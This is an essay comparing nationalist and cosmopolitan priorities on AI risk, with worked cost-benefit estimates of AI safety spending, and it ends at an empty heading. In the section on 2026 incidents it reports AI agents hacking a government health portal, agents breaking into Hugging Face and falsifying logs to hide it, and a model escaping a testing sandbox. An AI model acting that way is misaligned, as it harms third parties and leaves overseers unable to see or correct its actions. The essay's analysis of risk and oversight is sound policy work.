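# Where nationalist and cosmopolitan priorities on AI risk agree and where they split

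## What do nationalist and cosmopolitan views of AI risk each count?

On a nationalist view, a government that regulates or builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should give its own people's interests more weight than foreigners'. On a cosmopolitan view, it should weigh everyone's interests equally, whatever their country. People who hold either view oppose human extinction and want people to stay in control of AI. They disagree about who should get the gains from AI, how a government may treat the people of rival countries, and how much risk of catastrophe to accept for the sake of beating those countries.

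### A six-month delay

Suppose a company in the leading country has finished training a powerful AI system, and the government is deciding whether to delay its release for six months while testers look for dangerous behaviour.

The company aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field, and this system is a big step towards it. The testers most want to rule out loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. A system that has copied itself onto computers its makers cannot reach, and that keeps pursuing a goal nobody gave it, would count as loss of control, but a chatbot that gives bad medical advice would not, because its makers can withdraw it.

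The government also has to consider a rival. In a race, rival states or their companies each speed up AI development because they fear the other will get ahead, so a race can start even if both sides would prefer to go slowly. Sometimes they fear only losing market share. The larger worry is a decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough to let one state impose its will on all others. An example would be a lead that let a state disable every other country's weapons, but not a six-month lead in coding assistants.

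Nationalists and cosmopolitans both weigh the chance that testing prevents a catastrophe, the benefits that people miss while they wait, and the loss of part of the lead. A pure nationalist counts each only as far as it affects compatriots, while a cosmopolitan counts the effects on everyone. Preventing a catastrophe is therefore worth much more to a cosmopolitan, since most of the people it would kill live abroad. The missed benefits also count for more, perhaps disproportionately so if a new medicine would do most of its good in poor countries. But the lost lead may matter less, because part of what the leading country loses goes to the people of the rival country, who now count as well. It still matters a lot to cosmopolitans only if they expect the rival to use its position badly for the world as a whole.

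### The weight on foreigners

One number captures most of this difference. Let w, the weight on foreigners, be how much a foreigner's welfare counts against a compatriot's. It is 0 for a purely national view and 1 for a fully cosmopolitan one. At w = 0.1, a benefit to ten foreigners counts as much as the same benefit to one compatriot. The value of a policy is then:

value = net benefit to compatriots + w × net benefit to foreigners

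In an invented example, the leading country has 300 million people in a world of 8 billion, and testing lowers the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone by 0.1 percentage points. The example converts the harms of waiting (missed medicine and the lost lead) into an equivalent number of lives.

| | Compatriots | Foreigners |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives that testing saves | 300,000 | 7,700,000 |
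| Cost of waiting, in lives | 400,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Net benefit of the delay | −100,000 | +5,700,000 |

The government releases the system at once if w = 0 and waits if w = 1, where waiting is better by a huge margin. It switches to waiting at w = 100,000 ÷ 5,700,000, or about 0.018. A government that counted a foreigner as a fiftieth of a compatriot would already choose the delay, because there are almost 26 foreigners for every compatriot.

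The weight w can change a decision only when one option is better for compatriots and the other is better for foreigners. If waiting caused compatriots a loss equivalent to 200,000 lives instead of 400,000, the delay would benefit both groups, and every government with a w of 0 or more would choose it.

Giving foreign lives more weight does not always favour caution either. Suppose waiting still leads to 200,000 deaths at home, but leads to 9 million abroad because people there badly need the new medicine. A pure nationalist would then delay, while anyone who gives foreign lives a weight above about 0.08 would want the system released.

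### How philosophers and the public set the weight

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism*, David Miller, a political philosopher who has defended nationalism for three decades, finds the same core beliefs in every form of the doctrine: nations are real and valuable, their members owe one another special duties that they do not owe to human beings in general, and each nation has a claim to govern itself. The weight w represents only the belief in special duties. It does not capture the claim to self-government, since a nationalist may object to living under a rival's AI-backed rule even if the rival governs well and leaves nobody poorer.

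Miller defends special duties between compatriots by comparing nationality to friendship. A friendship is good in itself, beyond any favours that friends do each other, and part of being a friend is having duties to the other person. If belonging to a nation is like friendship in both ways, it creates duties too. Critics such as Jeff McMahan reply that friends know each other, whereas members of a nation are mostly strangers who assume a shared character that is partly an illusion. Miller claims only that the case for national duties is "contestable but not entirely implausible".

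Even a successful argument of this kind does not reduce w to 0. Miller discusses a pandemic in which vaccine is scarce. A cosmopolitan would vaccinate the most vulnerable people first, wherever they live. Someone who gives priority to compatriots would vaccinate all compatriots at serious risk, then send doses to countries without any. Under the second policy, a healthy young compatriot waits behind a frail foreigner, which could not happen if w were 0. Miller also describes a "morally bounded" nationalism, which lets people favour compatriots only in ways that do no significant harm to outsiders. A Carnegie Council review of his *National Responsibility and Global Justice* distinguishes his position from both recent cosmopolitan theories and a narrow "citizens-only" account of what people owe.

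Cosmopolitans also vary along the scale. According to Pauline Kleingeld and Eric Brown in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002), they share the idea that all human beings are, or can and should be, citizens of a single community. Strict cosmopolitans hold that the duty to help someone is no stronger when that person is a compatriot, so for them w = 1. Moderate cosmopolitans accept a duty to help people everywhere but add special duties to compatriots, which puts them somewhere below 1.

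Moderates and strict cosmopolitans disagree about reciprocity, among other things. Moderates say that people receive benefits from their fellow citizens and owe something in return. Strict cosmopolitans answer that those benefits come from the state, and that people repay it by obeying its laws and cooperating with it. Gratitude to a state does not seem to require caring less about strangers abroad.

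In *Cosmopolitanism*, Kwame Anthony Appiah (2006) defends "a partial cosmopolitanism" in which local loyalties are legitimate but never justify forgetting that each person has responsibilities to every other. He sides with neither the nationalist who abandons all foreigners nor the cosmopolitan who regards friends and fellow citizens with icy impartiality. Under the definitions above, Appiah and the moderates hold a nationalist view with a high w, though they would probably not expect that label. The labels don't separate views well in the middle of the scale, where a moderate cosmopolitan and a bounded nationalist might choose the same number.

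A government's conduct also doesn't reliably show how much weight it gives to foreigners. A strict cosmopolitan can favour serving compatriots when this is the best way to help people in general, so a government that spends its whole AI safety budget at home might still give foreigners a weight of 1, the same as compatriots.

Most people outside philosophy also seem to sit between the extremes. *Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) uses a survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Each respondent divided a hypothetical $1,000 between pairs of equally well-off people, keeping nothing. One question paired a random compatriot with a random person from anywhere in the world, and respondents favoured the compatriot relatively strongly. Other questions paired a stranger from the respondent's own country with a relative, friend, neighbour or member of the same religious or ethnic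 group. Across all the questions, about 26 percent of respondents always split the money equally, while 17 percent gave the stranger a fifth or less. The average share given to strangers ranged from around 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia.

These figures are not estimates of w, because they mix attitudes to foreigners with attitudes to strangers at home, and the money was imaginary. Even without these problems, estimating w would require an assumption about how much good each extra dollar does. If the last dollar helps as much as the first, anyone with w below 1 should give everything to the compatriot. If the good done rises with the logarithm of the gift, a giver divides the money between compatriot and foreigner in the ratio 1 to w, so a split of $750 and $250 implies that w is one third.

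The survey is better evidence that people who favour their own group mostly believe they ought to. VoxEU's *Moral universalism* reports that the answers hardly changed when some respondents were asked to split the money as they thought morally right. If people regretted their partiality, an appeal to conscience could raise w.

A single number is still a simplification. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues that partiality to fellow nationals applies only in particular contexts or to particular goods. Someone might reasonably want most of the tax revenue from AI to stay in their own country (a low w for income) and still think that risking a foreigner's life is as bad as risking a compatriot's (a w of 1 for killing).

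The purely national setting, w = 0, is therefore a test assumption, and few nationalists hold it as a moral view. An argument at this setting, called a national-interest case, counts only gains and losses to one country's own people. The test is useful because it is demanding for safety measures. If a delay helps foreigners on balance and passes at w = 0, it also passes at every higher weight, so its supporters don't need to settle how much foreigners' interests should count. For a policy that harms foreigners, such as sabotaging a rival's data centres, w = 0 is the most lenient setting, so passing shows much less.

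### What the weight leaves out

People often take national partiality for other attitudes that happen to accompany it.

One of these is greater concern for people alive now than for people not yet born. Miller describes a nation as a community that extends across generations, so a nationalist may care a great deal about compatriots living in the 23rd century. A cosmopolitan may care only about the eight billion people alive today. A government that accepted a higher risk of extinction to get AI-designed medicines to today's patients sooner would be favouring the present over the future, whether it gave the medicines to its own citizens or to the world. The arithmetic above counted only the living. Adding future generations raises the stakes of extinction at both w = 0 and w = 1.

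A regime's interest in its own survival is different from the interests of the population it governs. According to Miller in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary writers on patriotism stress that love of country does not mean support for the state and may require opposing it. A ruling party that used AI surveillance to make its removal impossible would serve the regime but could leave its people much worse off.

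Speakers easily mix a nation's interests with those of its regime. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week*, geoffreymiller (2025), a psychology professor and self-described patriot, suggested that Xi Jinping might come to see a Chinese-made superintelligence as a threat because it would ruin everything the Han Chinese people love and because the Chinese Communist Party would lose all its power to it. Only the first reason belongs in a national-interest case. The second is a motive of the regime, though it could still influence what the party does.

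Relative gains measure a country's position against a rival, not how well off its own people are. Suppose an agreement on AI would double incomes at home and triple them in the rival country. A government that cares about relative gains for their own sake would reject it. A government at w = 0 would sign, because it wants its own people to be richer and is indifferent to how foreigners fare. A government that wanted foreigners to do worse would have a weight below 0, which is hostility rather than mere partiality.

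In practice the distinction is less clear, because a government at w = 0 may also refuse if it expects the rival to spend its new wealth on weapons and use them. Its concern is still the future welfare of its own people, so evidence that the rival could not or would not attack ought to change its decision, whereas a government that simply wanted to stay ahead of the rival would still refuse.

Two questions remain. The first is which decisions about AI a government would make the same way at w = 0 and at w = 1. The second is whether the national-interest case can move states, which takes both a sound argument and a government willing to act on it. A talk by geoffreymiller shows that a sound argument may not be enough. He called for an immediate worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, and he argued for it mostly from what his conservative American audience already valued, such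 as jobs, marriage and faith. To the objection that China would carry on regardless, he replied that the two countries are racing off a cliff and that both will stop once they realise it. That would require each government to believe in the danger and to believe that the other does too.

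## Which dangers from AI do both views oppose?

The two views agree most clearly on opposing human extinction, because it would kill a country's own citizens along with everyone else. In the earlier example of a country of 300 million people in a world of 8 billion, a government with w = 0 would count 300 million deaths and a government with w = 1 would count 8 billion, but in both cases that is everyone the government cares about.

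It helps to ask what share of the people a government values would die in a given disaster, counting each foreigner at the weight w:

share lost = (compatriots killed + w × foreigners killed) ÷ (all compatriots + w × all foreigners)

Extinction makes the numerator and denominator equal, so the share lost is 100 percent for every value of w. The share lost in a smaller disaster is also the same for every w if the disaster harms all countries in the same proportion. For example, if a pandemic kills one person in ten in every country, the share lost is 10 percent for any government.

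If a war kills 500 million people abroad and nobody at home, a cosmopolitan government (w = 1) counts a loss of about 6 percent and would probably call it the worst event in history. A purely national government (w = 0) counts no loss. If an attack instead kills 3 million compatriots and no foreigners, the national government counts a loss of 1 percent and the cosmopolitan government only about 0.04 percent. So whether the two views take a danger equally seriously depends on how evenly the harm is spread between the home country and the rest of the world, and hardly at all on its size.

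Showing that both views oppose loss of control takes more argument than showing that they oppose extinction, because a dangerous machine does not always endanger its owner. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said in September 2026 that if there are going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots ...", as CBS News reported in *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. His preference makes sense at w = 0 if the robots obey a government, but if they obey nobody, it makes no difference to their victims which country built them.

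In his talk to national conservatives, geoffreymiller put this point in nationalist terms, saying that superintelligent systems "won't be American in any meaningful sense" and comparing them to immigrants who would never assimilate and could multiply into the billions. He also described the race between the two countries as a game that the AI itself might join as a third player, after which it would win every later game against both.

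That argument works best for an AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently replace people in deciding what happens to the world. It is weaker for smaller failures. If a system escaped its makers for a week and damaged only one foreign hospital, a government concerned only with its own country could ignore the damage.

### Sorting the dangers

The table shows the results of the same test for eight dangers. A government that cares only about its own people has full reason to prevent a danger that would hurt them as badly as anyone else, partial reason if only some of the harm would reach them, and no reason if all of it would stay abroad.

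| Danger | Who suffers | Reason to prevent it at w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Everyone | Full |
| AI takeover | Everyone | Full |
| Worldwide engineered pandemic | People in every country | Full |
| Great-power war | Mostly the countries that fight | Partial for bystanders, full for those who would fight |
| Cyberattack that spreads | Users of the vulnerable software, wherever they live | Partial |
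| Attack on one country | The target | Full for the target, none for others |
| Job losses | Workers in the industries and countries affected | Full at home, none abroad |
| Subordination to a foreign power | The people of the weaker country | Full for that country, none for others |

No AI takeover or worldwide engineered pandemic has happened, so these entries are based on reasoning about how the harm would spread, and several could change.

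The pandemic is a fully shared danger only while no government is confident that it can protect its own population. A state that had secretly stockpiled a vaccine might think it could escape the disease. It would be gambling heavily that the virus would not mutate, but at w = 0 deaths abroad would not deter it. Terrorism is a simpler case, because neither the United States nor China can assume that terrorists would target the other. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, makes this argument for cooperation against malicious users of AI. Wong adds that rogue states might try to extort concessions from other governments by threatening to release AI agents that nobody fully controls.

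How much a war would harm national interests depends on the country. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, warns in the Centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) that AI could raise the odds of military escalation and even nuclear war. The United States and China would be the most likely combatants, so each has strong reason to avoid such a war. A distant neutral country would suffer mainly through fallout and lost trade.

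If geoffreymiller is right about job losses, they would move to the top of the table. He expects superintelligence and humanlike robots to leave every human, including Americans, permanently unemployed within a few decades. Under milder forecasts, the harm is uneven because a country that is home to the AI companies can tax their profits to support its own unemployed, and most countries cannot.

The two views differ most on subordination. A purely national government can have a reason to subordinate another country, since doing so may be a victory for its own. President Trump has said that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI, for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI). A cosmopolitan would first want to know how the winner would treat everyone else.

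### Statements of shared concern

Chinese leaders have also spoken about loss of control. In his July 2026 speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, published as *Full text*, Xi (2026) called for AI to stay "always under human control" and for measures to "forestall loss of control". A month earlier, Premier Li Qiang told a business audience that the risks of "losing control of technology" were growing, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Artificial intelligence hopes meet global risks at Summer Davos*.

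Speeches to foreign guests are weak evidence of what a government believes. Chinese regulators' documents are somewhat better evidence, because the first came about two years before the 2026 talks with Washington. According to NDTV's *Explained*, a safety framework issued in September 2024 under the guidance of China's internet regulator did not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The regulator's 2025 revision added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and an expert commentary on its website connected loss of control to human survival. The minister of state security has warned of a different danger, a threat to political stability, as Business Standard reported in *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

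None of this shows how much weight Beijing gives to foreigners. In the same speech Xi asked countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others". That sounds cosmopolitan, but a Chinese leader who gave foreigners no weight (w = 0) would also have good reason to say it, because the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China on national security grounds.

American officials use milder language. On 10 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that talks with China should guard against shared risks and that he expected the two sides to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After meeting Xi nine days later, Trump said that both of them wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). Neither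 man mentioned extinction in those remarks, and in September Trump had dismissed warnings of an AI threat as a "sick conspiracy" (CBS News). The American statements are therefore stronger evidence of agreement on keeping people in charge, especially of weapons, than of agreement that AI might kill everyone.

Some American nationalists do say the latter. When geoffreymiller told his audience five things that superintelligence would ruin, he put the survival of the species first. He claimed that most AI safety experts see at least a 20 percent chance that it would soon doom humanity, and he put his own estimate well above 50 percent. Wong cites a lower figure, 10 to 20 percent within three decades, from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent,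 according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026). All of these estimates are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases.

Then geoffreymiller largely dropped the subject of extinction and spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He said he did this because many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" when he talks about extinction, which they find speculative or distant. His listeners presumably did not want to die, but he had found that people can be unmoved even by a danger that would destroy their whole nation.

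Scientists tend to describe the dangers of AI as threats to all of humanity. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement in May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, told CBS News that this generation's choices will determine whether human civilisation survives. Neither appeal mentions a country, yet a nationalist could endorse both without changing w. Greminger relies on this when he argues that a shared instinct for self-preservation may be enough to get rivals to negotiate. He asks governments only to recognise a common threat, not to care about each other's citizens.

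### Two incidents in 2026

Small failures to control AI have already caused harm across borders. In June 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out online tasks by itself) belonging to the American company OpenAI opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The harm fell on the Australian government and, if the files held personal information, on patients who may never have dealt with OpenAI.

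In July nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, another American company, whose website developers around the world use to share AI models. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that the break-in happened during a safety exercise and that the agents falsified logs to try to hide their activity. NDTV reports that Hugging Face analysed the break-in with a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful.

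After the fact, a purely national government in Washington would count the Hugging Face break-in in full and the Australian breach only for its diplomatic harm. But a government has to set its safety rules before it knows where the next agent will go. Suppose each such accident does $100 million of damage and one in four hits an American victim. A government with w = 0 would then count an average of $25 million per accident, and one with w = 1 would count the whole $100 million. This is what "partial reason" means in the table.

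An AI failure may harm a country more than the direct damage at home suggests, because a victim abroad can retaliate. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. If Beijing mistook an accident for an attack and retaliated, a failure that at first harmed only Chinese people would then harm Americans too. An accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital, an example Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA, could start such a crisis.

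The US government also cannot protect Americans by supervising only American companies. NDTV reports that in August a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the sandbox (an isolated computer environment) in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Even if the government in any of these countries cared only about its own citizens, it would have some reason to want the others' labs to be careful.

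People could still shut the agents down in both OpenAI incidents, so neither was a full loss of control. The incidents are better evidence that AI accidents cross borders than that an AI could take over.

### How much to give up

Two governments can both regard extinction as the worst possible outcome and still make opposite decisions about AI. In September 2026, China's government issued warnings about AI but rejected American calls to slow development (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told CBS News that Beijing sees a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance.

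In Washington, Bessent said in June that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump told reporters at the November summit that AI has harmful elements that need careful management, and he opposed global regulation the same day (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Frudd reports that he is open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

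A person could hold any of these positions and sincerely want humanity to survive. They might think extinction very unlikely, doubt that slowing down would help while the rival carries on, or believe that life under the rival would be almost as bad. The probability alone can make a large difference. If a delay removes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, it saves 300 expected lives in a country of 300 million, and a government that counts only its own citizens might reasonably decide that the lost medicine and growth matter more. If the delay removes a one-in-a-hundred chance, it saves 3 million expected lives in that country.

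## How much AI safety would a country pay for if it counted only its own citizens?

Most safety measures save far fewer than 3 million expected lives, so a government has to compare the lives saved with the money spent. US agencies do this routinely for roads and pollution. They use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount government analysts assign to preventing one expected death, based on what people pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Analysts get such figures by asking people, or by looking at what they pay for bike helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

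### A test for the United States

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They want to show that the case for prevention doesn't depend on caring about distant generations. Their main calculation also leaves out foreigners, so it is a national-interest case (w = 0). It has five steps:

1. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so if a catastrophe happens, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it.
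2. Cutting the decade's risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million a life, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole bill at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the $1.27 trillion to $646 billion.

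The package is expected to cost less than $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and counting only those years still leaves $517 billion in benefits.

These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction than 0.1. At 0.5 points, with the department's main value of $11.8 million a life and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

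The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is also modest, about a twentieth of the risk they start from. They combine the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war) into a risk of about 1.85 percent per decade. That gives the average American roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

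### The AI share of the bill

AI makes up very little of this package. Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs total $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion is for pandemic measures such as prototype vaccines and a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety research and governance get up to $10 billion over the decade. The result for the whole package is therefore weak evidence about AI spending, so the calculation is worth redoing for AI alone.

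On the same assumptions, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans. Spending $10 billion would therefore pay for itself if it cut the risk by about 0.0016 points, or 1 in 65,000, which would save about 2,800 American lives in expectation. If Ord's estimate of AI risk is right, that is only about 1/700 of the decade's AI risk.

A smaller country benefits less from the same reduction in risk because it has fewer people to protect. The table gives the reduction in risk at which each amount of spending breaks even, calculated from Shulman and Thornley's assumptions with the same value per life in both countries.

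| Cost over the decade | United States (330 million people) | Country of 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1 in 6.5 million | 1 in 98,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 9,800 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 65,000 | 1 in 980 |
| $310 billion | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 32 |

To justify spending $10 billion alone, a country the size of Norway or New Zealand would have to cut the risk by about 0.1 percentage points, 66 times as much as the United States would. If a government counted all 8 billion people at the American value per life, a cut of 1 in 1.6 million would be enough. That last figure somewhat overstates the cosmopolitan case, since people in poor countries pay less to reduce their risks and analysts usually give their lives a lower dollar value.

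The bottom row is about 1 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) for one year. It matters because research is the cheap part of AI safety. Holding back a valuable system for six months could easily cost the economy $310 billion, not counting any harm from falling behind a rival.

### How much of GDP?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks what share of its income a country should give up each year to make extinction by AI less likely. He starts with Covid-19. The United States lost about 4 percent of GDP while limiting a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and many AI experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. Jones grants that nobody has shown the 4 percent was the right amount.

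In his model a typical American divides income between consumption and safety. At the end of a period, perhaps ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and spending on safety lowers the chance that it does. The best split satisfies:

share spent on safety ÷ share consumed = responsiveness of the risk × size of the risk × value of life

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests at least 0.01. For the risk he takes 1 percent, and for the value of an average American's remaining life, 180 times a year's consumption (about $10 million). Multiplying the three gives 1.8 percent. To go beyond this rough figure, he has to say how risk falls as spending rises, and he makes these assumptions:

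| | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Part of that risk that money can remove | Half | None to all |
| Part of the removable risk that one full year's GDP eliminates | Half | 0 to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

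At the baseline, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Halving the initial risk lowers this to 8.3 percent, and if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the figure is 5.9 percent. Across 10 million simulations with values drawn from the ranges, the average was 8.1 percent. In 33.1 percent of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

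These shares look too high on Jones's own figures. He values the average remaining life, when the risk arrives, at about 120 years' consumption, so eliminating the half of a 1 percent risk that spending can remove is worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and removes only two thirds of that half, a benefit of about 0.4, so the country would pay about four times what it got. The cause seems to be that the March 2025 draft measures spending in decades of GDP but the value of life in years. With both in years, the first dollar of spending at the baseline returns about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations appear to have the same problem. Jones may have an answer to this, and he has kept to his conclusion. Gilson (2026) reports him recommending at least 1 percent of GDP, more than $310 billion a year.

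His simpler argument still holds after the correction. If a country values a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that is 5 to 10 percent of income, and it is the most the country should pay to remove the risk entirely. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 a head, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts each person's risk of death by at least about 0.085 percentage points.

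Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also estimate a ceiling on spending. They find that a planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the risk, even using the low probabilities favoured by Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks the danger is exaggerated. The estimate is a ceiling because it assumes the spending would remove the risk completely, which no real programme would do. The planner also acts for all of humanity, so the result doesn't show how much a country would spend if it counted only its own citizens.

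Jones values lives in much the same way as Shulman and Thornley, but they disagree about how much spending would reduce the risk. Jones's baseline assumes that spending a full year of US GDP would only halve the removable risk, which means $400 billion would lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same money to lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points, over 20 times as much. Jones's figure may well understate the effect of the first few billion dollars, since researchers would presumably start with the most promising work.

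### What governments spend

The main US body for testing advanced AI is a small centre in the Commerce Department. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its allocation was unchanged, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The $10 million is about 3 cents per American per year. Shulman and Thornley's AI budget would be $1 billion a year, a hundred times as much.

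Some politicians want to narrow the gap. FedScoop reports that a House bill would give the centre $20 million a year, and that its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for the larger sum but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. By the arithmetic above, $100 million a year for a decade would be worth spending if it cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 650,000.

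Britain spends more on its AI Security Institute than the United States spends on its counterpart, CAISI. According to DSIT (2025), Britain's science and technology ministry, the institute had £66 million in 2025/26 and will have £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to maintain its current operations. Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had earlier put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's, and its staff at more than three times. When Canada set up its own institute in 2024, it promised C$50 million over five years.

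Britain spends nearly 40 times as much per head on AI safety as the United States. If each government had set its budget by counting only the benefits to its own citizens, the United States ought to spend more per head than Britain. It has almost five times as many people to protect, and it is home to most of the leading AI companies, so it can regulate the systems that matter. The two governments must have had some other motive, or made no calculation at all.

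The comparison leaves out the safety research that the US government funds through other bodies (Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants from the National Science Foundation) and the safety researchers that AI companies employ. But neither comes near 1 percent of GDP. Growiec and Prettner describe total spending on AI safety research as close to zero percent of GDP, and tiny even compared with the AI industry's research budgets.

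### How far to trust the sums

The benefit depends on how much the package would reduce the risk of a catastrophe this decade, which nobody has measured. Shulman and Thornley put the reduction at 0.1 percentage points. To defend that figure, they ask the reader to imagine a great many worlds that fit everything we know about our own, and they claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. They call this a low bar, and admit that a full defence would take more room than they have.

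The benefits of pandemic prevention can be estimated from past pandemics. A pandemic as bad as Covid-19 happens about once a century, and one estimate put the American cost of Covid-19 at $16 trillion. Cutting the annual risk of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost, even if none of them prevents a larger disaster. AI has no comparable record. AI safety research could achieve nothing if the company that causes the disaster never reads it. It could even do harm if better control over today's systems encourages companies to release future systems sooner.

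The estimates of harm are uncertain too. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work like Jones's for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals differ from what people intended) will harm humans. If only one in ten would, preventing misalignment would be worth a tenth as much, and the American break-even point for $10 billion would rise from 1 in 65,000 to 1 in 6,500.

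The AI calculation favours spending even if much of this doubt is justified. Suppose a $10 billion programme has only a 1 in 20 chance of working, and would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points if it did. The expected cut is 0.005 points, and the programme is still worth about three times its cost. But nobody can tell a programme that cuts the risk by 1 in 65,000, the threshold, from one that cuts it by 1 in 6 million, so almost any AI safety scheme could claim to pass. The figures are decent evidence that the United States should spend more than $10 million a year, but they don't help much in choosing what to spend it on.

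Another worry is that analysts derive the value of a statistical life from small risks, while a catastrophe kills billions. At $7 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth about $2,300 trillion, or 75 years of GDP, which no country could pay to avoid certain death. This is less of a problem for Shulman and Thornley, whose package lowers each American's risk by only 0.055 percentage points over ten years. That is about 1 in 18,000 a year, well within the range of risks that workers accept for higher pay. The objection is more serious for Jones. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk, and his model allows for this only partly, by making each further sacrifice of income hurt more.

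Mass death may also be worse than the same number of separate deaths. Someone who buys a helmet is protecting only themselves, but in a catastrophe they would also lose their children, their friends and their country. Counting those losses would raise the benefit. A government could instead lower its estimate by valuing a year of healthy life at $50,000, a figure American researchers often cite. Shulman and Thornley calculate that at $100,000 per year, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about $412 billion. At $50,000 it would be worth about $206 billion, so the full package would be worth its cost if it cut the risk by 0.5 points, but not if it cut it by 0.1. The AI part would need to cut the risk by 1 in 21,000 to be worth its cost.

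### Why a country stops paying too soon

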